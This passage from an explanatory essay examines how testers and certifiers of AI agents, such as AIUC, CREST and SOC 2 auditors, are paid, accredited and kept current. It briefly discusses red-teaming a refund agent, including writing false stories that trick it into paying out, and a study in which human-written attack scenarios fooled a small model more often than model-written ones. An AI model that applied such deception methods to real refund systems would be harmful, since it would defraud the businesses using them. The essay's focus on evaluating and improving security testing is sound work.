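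AIUC has more roles than a rating agency did. It writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that earn them. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI, a British certification company, audits vendors' policies and controls for AIUC-1 and also certifies companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Under an older arrangement, three outside accreditation bodies check BSI's ISO 42001 work, whereas AIUC itself decides who may audit for AIUC-1.

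AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because they would lose money if agents they certified went wrong. Rating agencies had no similar arrangement. But Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says that another insurer carries the full risk and that AIUC earns commissions, some of which depend on how the policies perform. If that is right, a bad year would cost AIUC some income, but the other insurer would pay the claims. Mindgard tests AI systems for a living and may gain from doubts about a competitor, but a buyer can ask AIUC how much of each claim it would pay.

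The insurance also protects against only some failures. An insurer wants to avoid large claims, so it has good reason to look for ways someone could steal money, but much less reason to look for small, unfair settlements that no customer will ever sue over.

Accountants rely on professional rules instead. In comments to the US government, the AICPA (2025) argued that accountants must follow accepted standards and have the right competence for each engagement, and that it monitors their work. Under those rules, an accountant has something to lose by signing a careless report. But the rules didn't prevent the problems Zeltser describes with SOC 2, and auditing a company's records doesn't prepare anyone to write a false story that would convince a refund agent. The rules allow accountants to bring in specialists, so it is important to know who they are.

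The conflict is milder when the buyer pays, as the shop did, because the buyer loses money if the firm misses a flaw. A vendor may lose a sale if the firm finds one. Few small shops could afford six weeks of testing, but twenty shops that use the same agent could split the bill and choose the firm together. Each shop would still have to check its own settings.

The contract can remove some of the temptation, whoever pays. The fee shouldn't depend on the result, and the firm shouldn't sell the vendor fixes that it will later test. AIUC's practice of helping vendors close gaps before it tests them is questionable under the second rule, though it probably makes the agents safer. Tests of European banks have another protection because a regulator supervises them.

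An independent tester also needs access. AI developers rarely let outsiders check their software, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. A vendor can let a firm write what it likes and still prevent bad findings by refusing to provide logs or connect the refund tool. Testers could treat such a refusal as a finding, as FedRAMP's old rules allowed. At a minimum, the report should list every access request the vendor refused.

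### Does accreditation measure skill?

A firm can have orderly procedures and still be bad at deceiving an agent. In tests by He and colleagues, human-written scenarios fooled a small open model far more often than model-written ones, though both sets went through the same procedure. An assessor who looked only at how the test was run would have rated the two sets equally.

CREST assesses the competence of a firm's testers, not only its paperwork, and has long offered practical exams in which individual penetration testers attack prepared systems. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of how many flaws accredited and unaccredited firms find in the same target. Accreditation may well be a sign of better testing, since incompetent firms would have trouble passing and careful firms are more likely to apply. Without a comparison, nobody knows how large the difference is, or whether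 a firm's skill with ordinary networks carries over to agents.

The speed of the first awards doesn't show how rigorous the assessments were either. CREST accredited ten firms for their use of AI within about five weeks of the launch. That could mean the assessments were light, or that the firms had prepared well for what was only an add-on to an existing accreditation. Benson had told *Infosecurity Magazine* that the launch would have meant less if members had needed several more months to qualify, but a longer wait could also have reflected a more demanding assessment.

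An accreditation body could compare testers of AI agents fairly and at fairly low cost. It could build a refund agent with ten planted flaws, then give each applicant an identical copy and the same number of days to find them. Outside organizers already assess laboratories that test blood or drinking water in a similar way, by sending them samples with known contents and checking their answers.

Such an exam would be crude. Ten flaws are enough to distinguish a firm that finds nine from one that finds three, but the difference between eight and six could easily be luck. Firms would also share what they found, so the organizer would have to keep changing the flaws. Planted flaws also tend to resemble known ones, so inventive testers would get less credit than they should. Even so, a client who saw a score of two out of ten would learn of a weakness that might not be apparent from a well-written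 methodology.

### When standards and certificates age

A standard that lists particular attacks will be out of date before many firms have met it. According to Simpson, CREST tries to avoid this by making its AI testing requirements independent of any particular technology. A requirement such as "use current methods" is easier to keep up to date, but it's harder to tell when a firm has failed it. The result depends heavily on whether the assessor knows what current methods are.

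AIUC takes the opposite approach and updates AIUC-1 every quarter, Sensiba says. This lets it add new attacks quickly, but two vendors certified in the same year may have met different requirements. To compare them, the shop would need to know the version of the standard as well as the version of each agent. The AICPA moves more slowly. It is revising the criteria for SOC 2 and will accept comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Slow revision holds companies to the same requirements for years, which makes their password policies easier to compare but is much less useful for comparing how well agents resist attacks that appeared last month.

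A certificate can also become outdated long before it expires. If the vendor switches to a new model the day after a quarterly test, shops could spend almost three months using an agent that no tester has attacked, while the certificate remains valid. More frequent testing would shorten that gap, but a vendor can change an agent at any time. A shop's contract can require the vendor to disclose any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions, and to rerun the old attacks before the new version handles any money.
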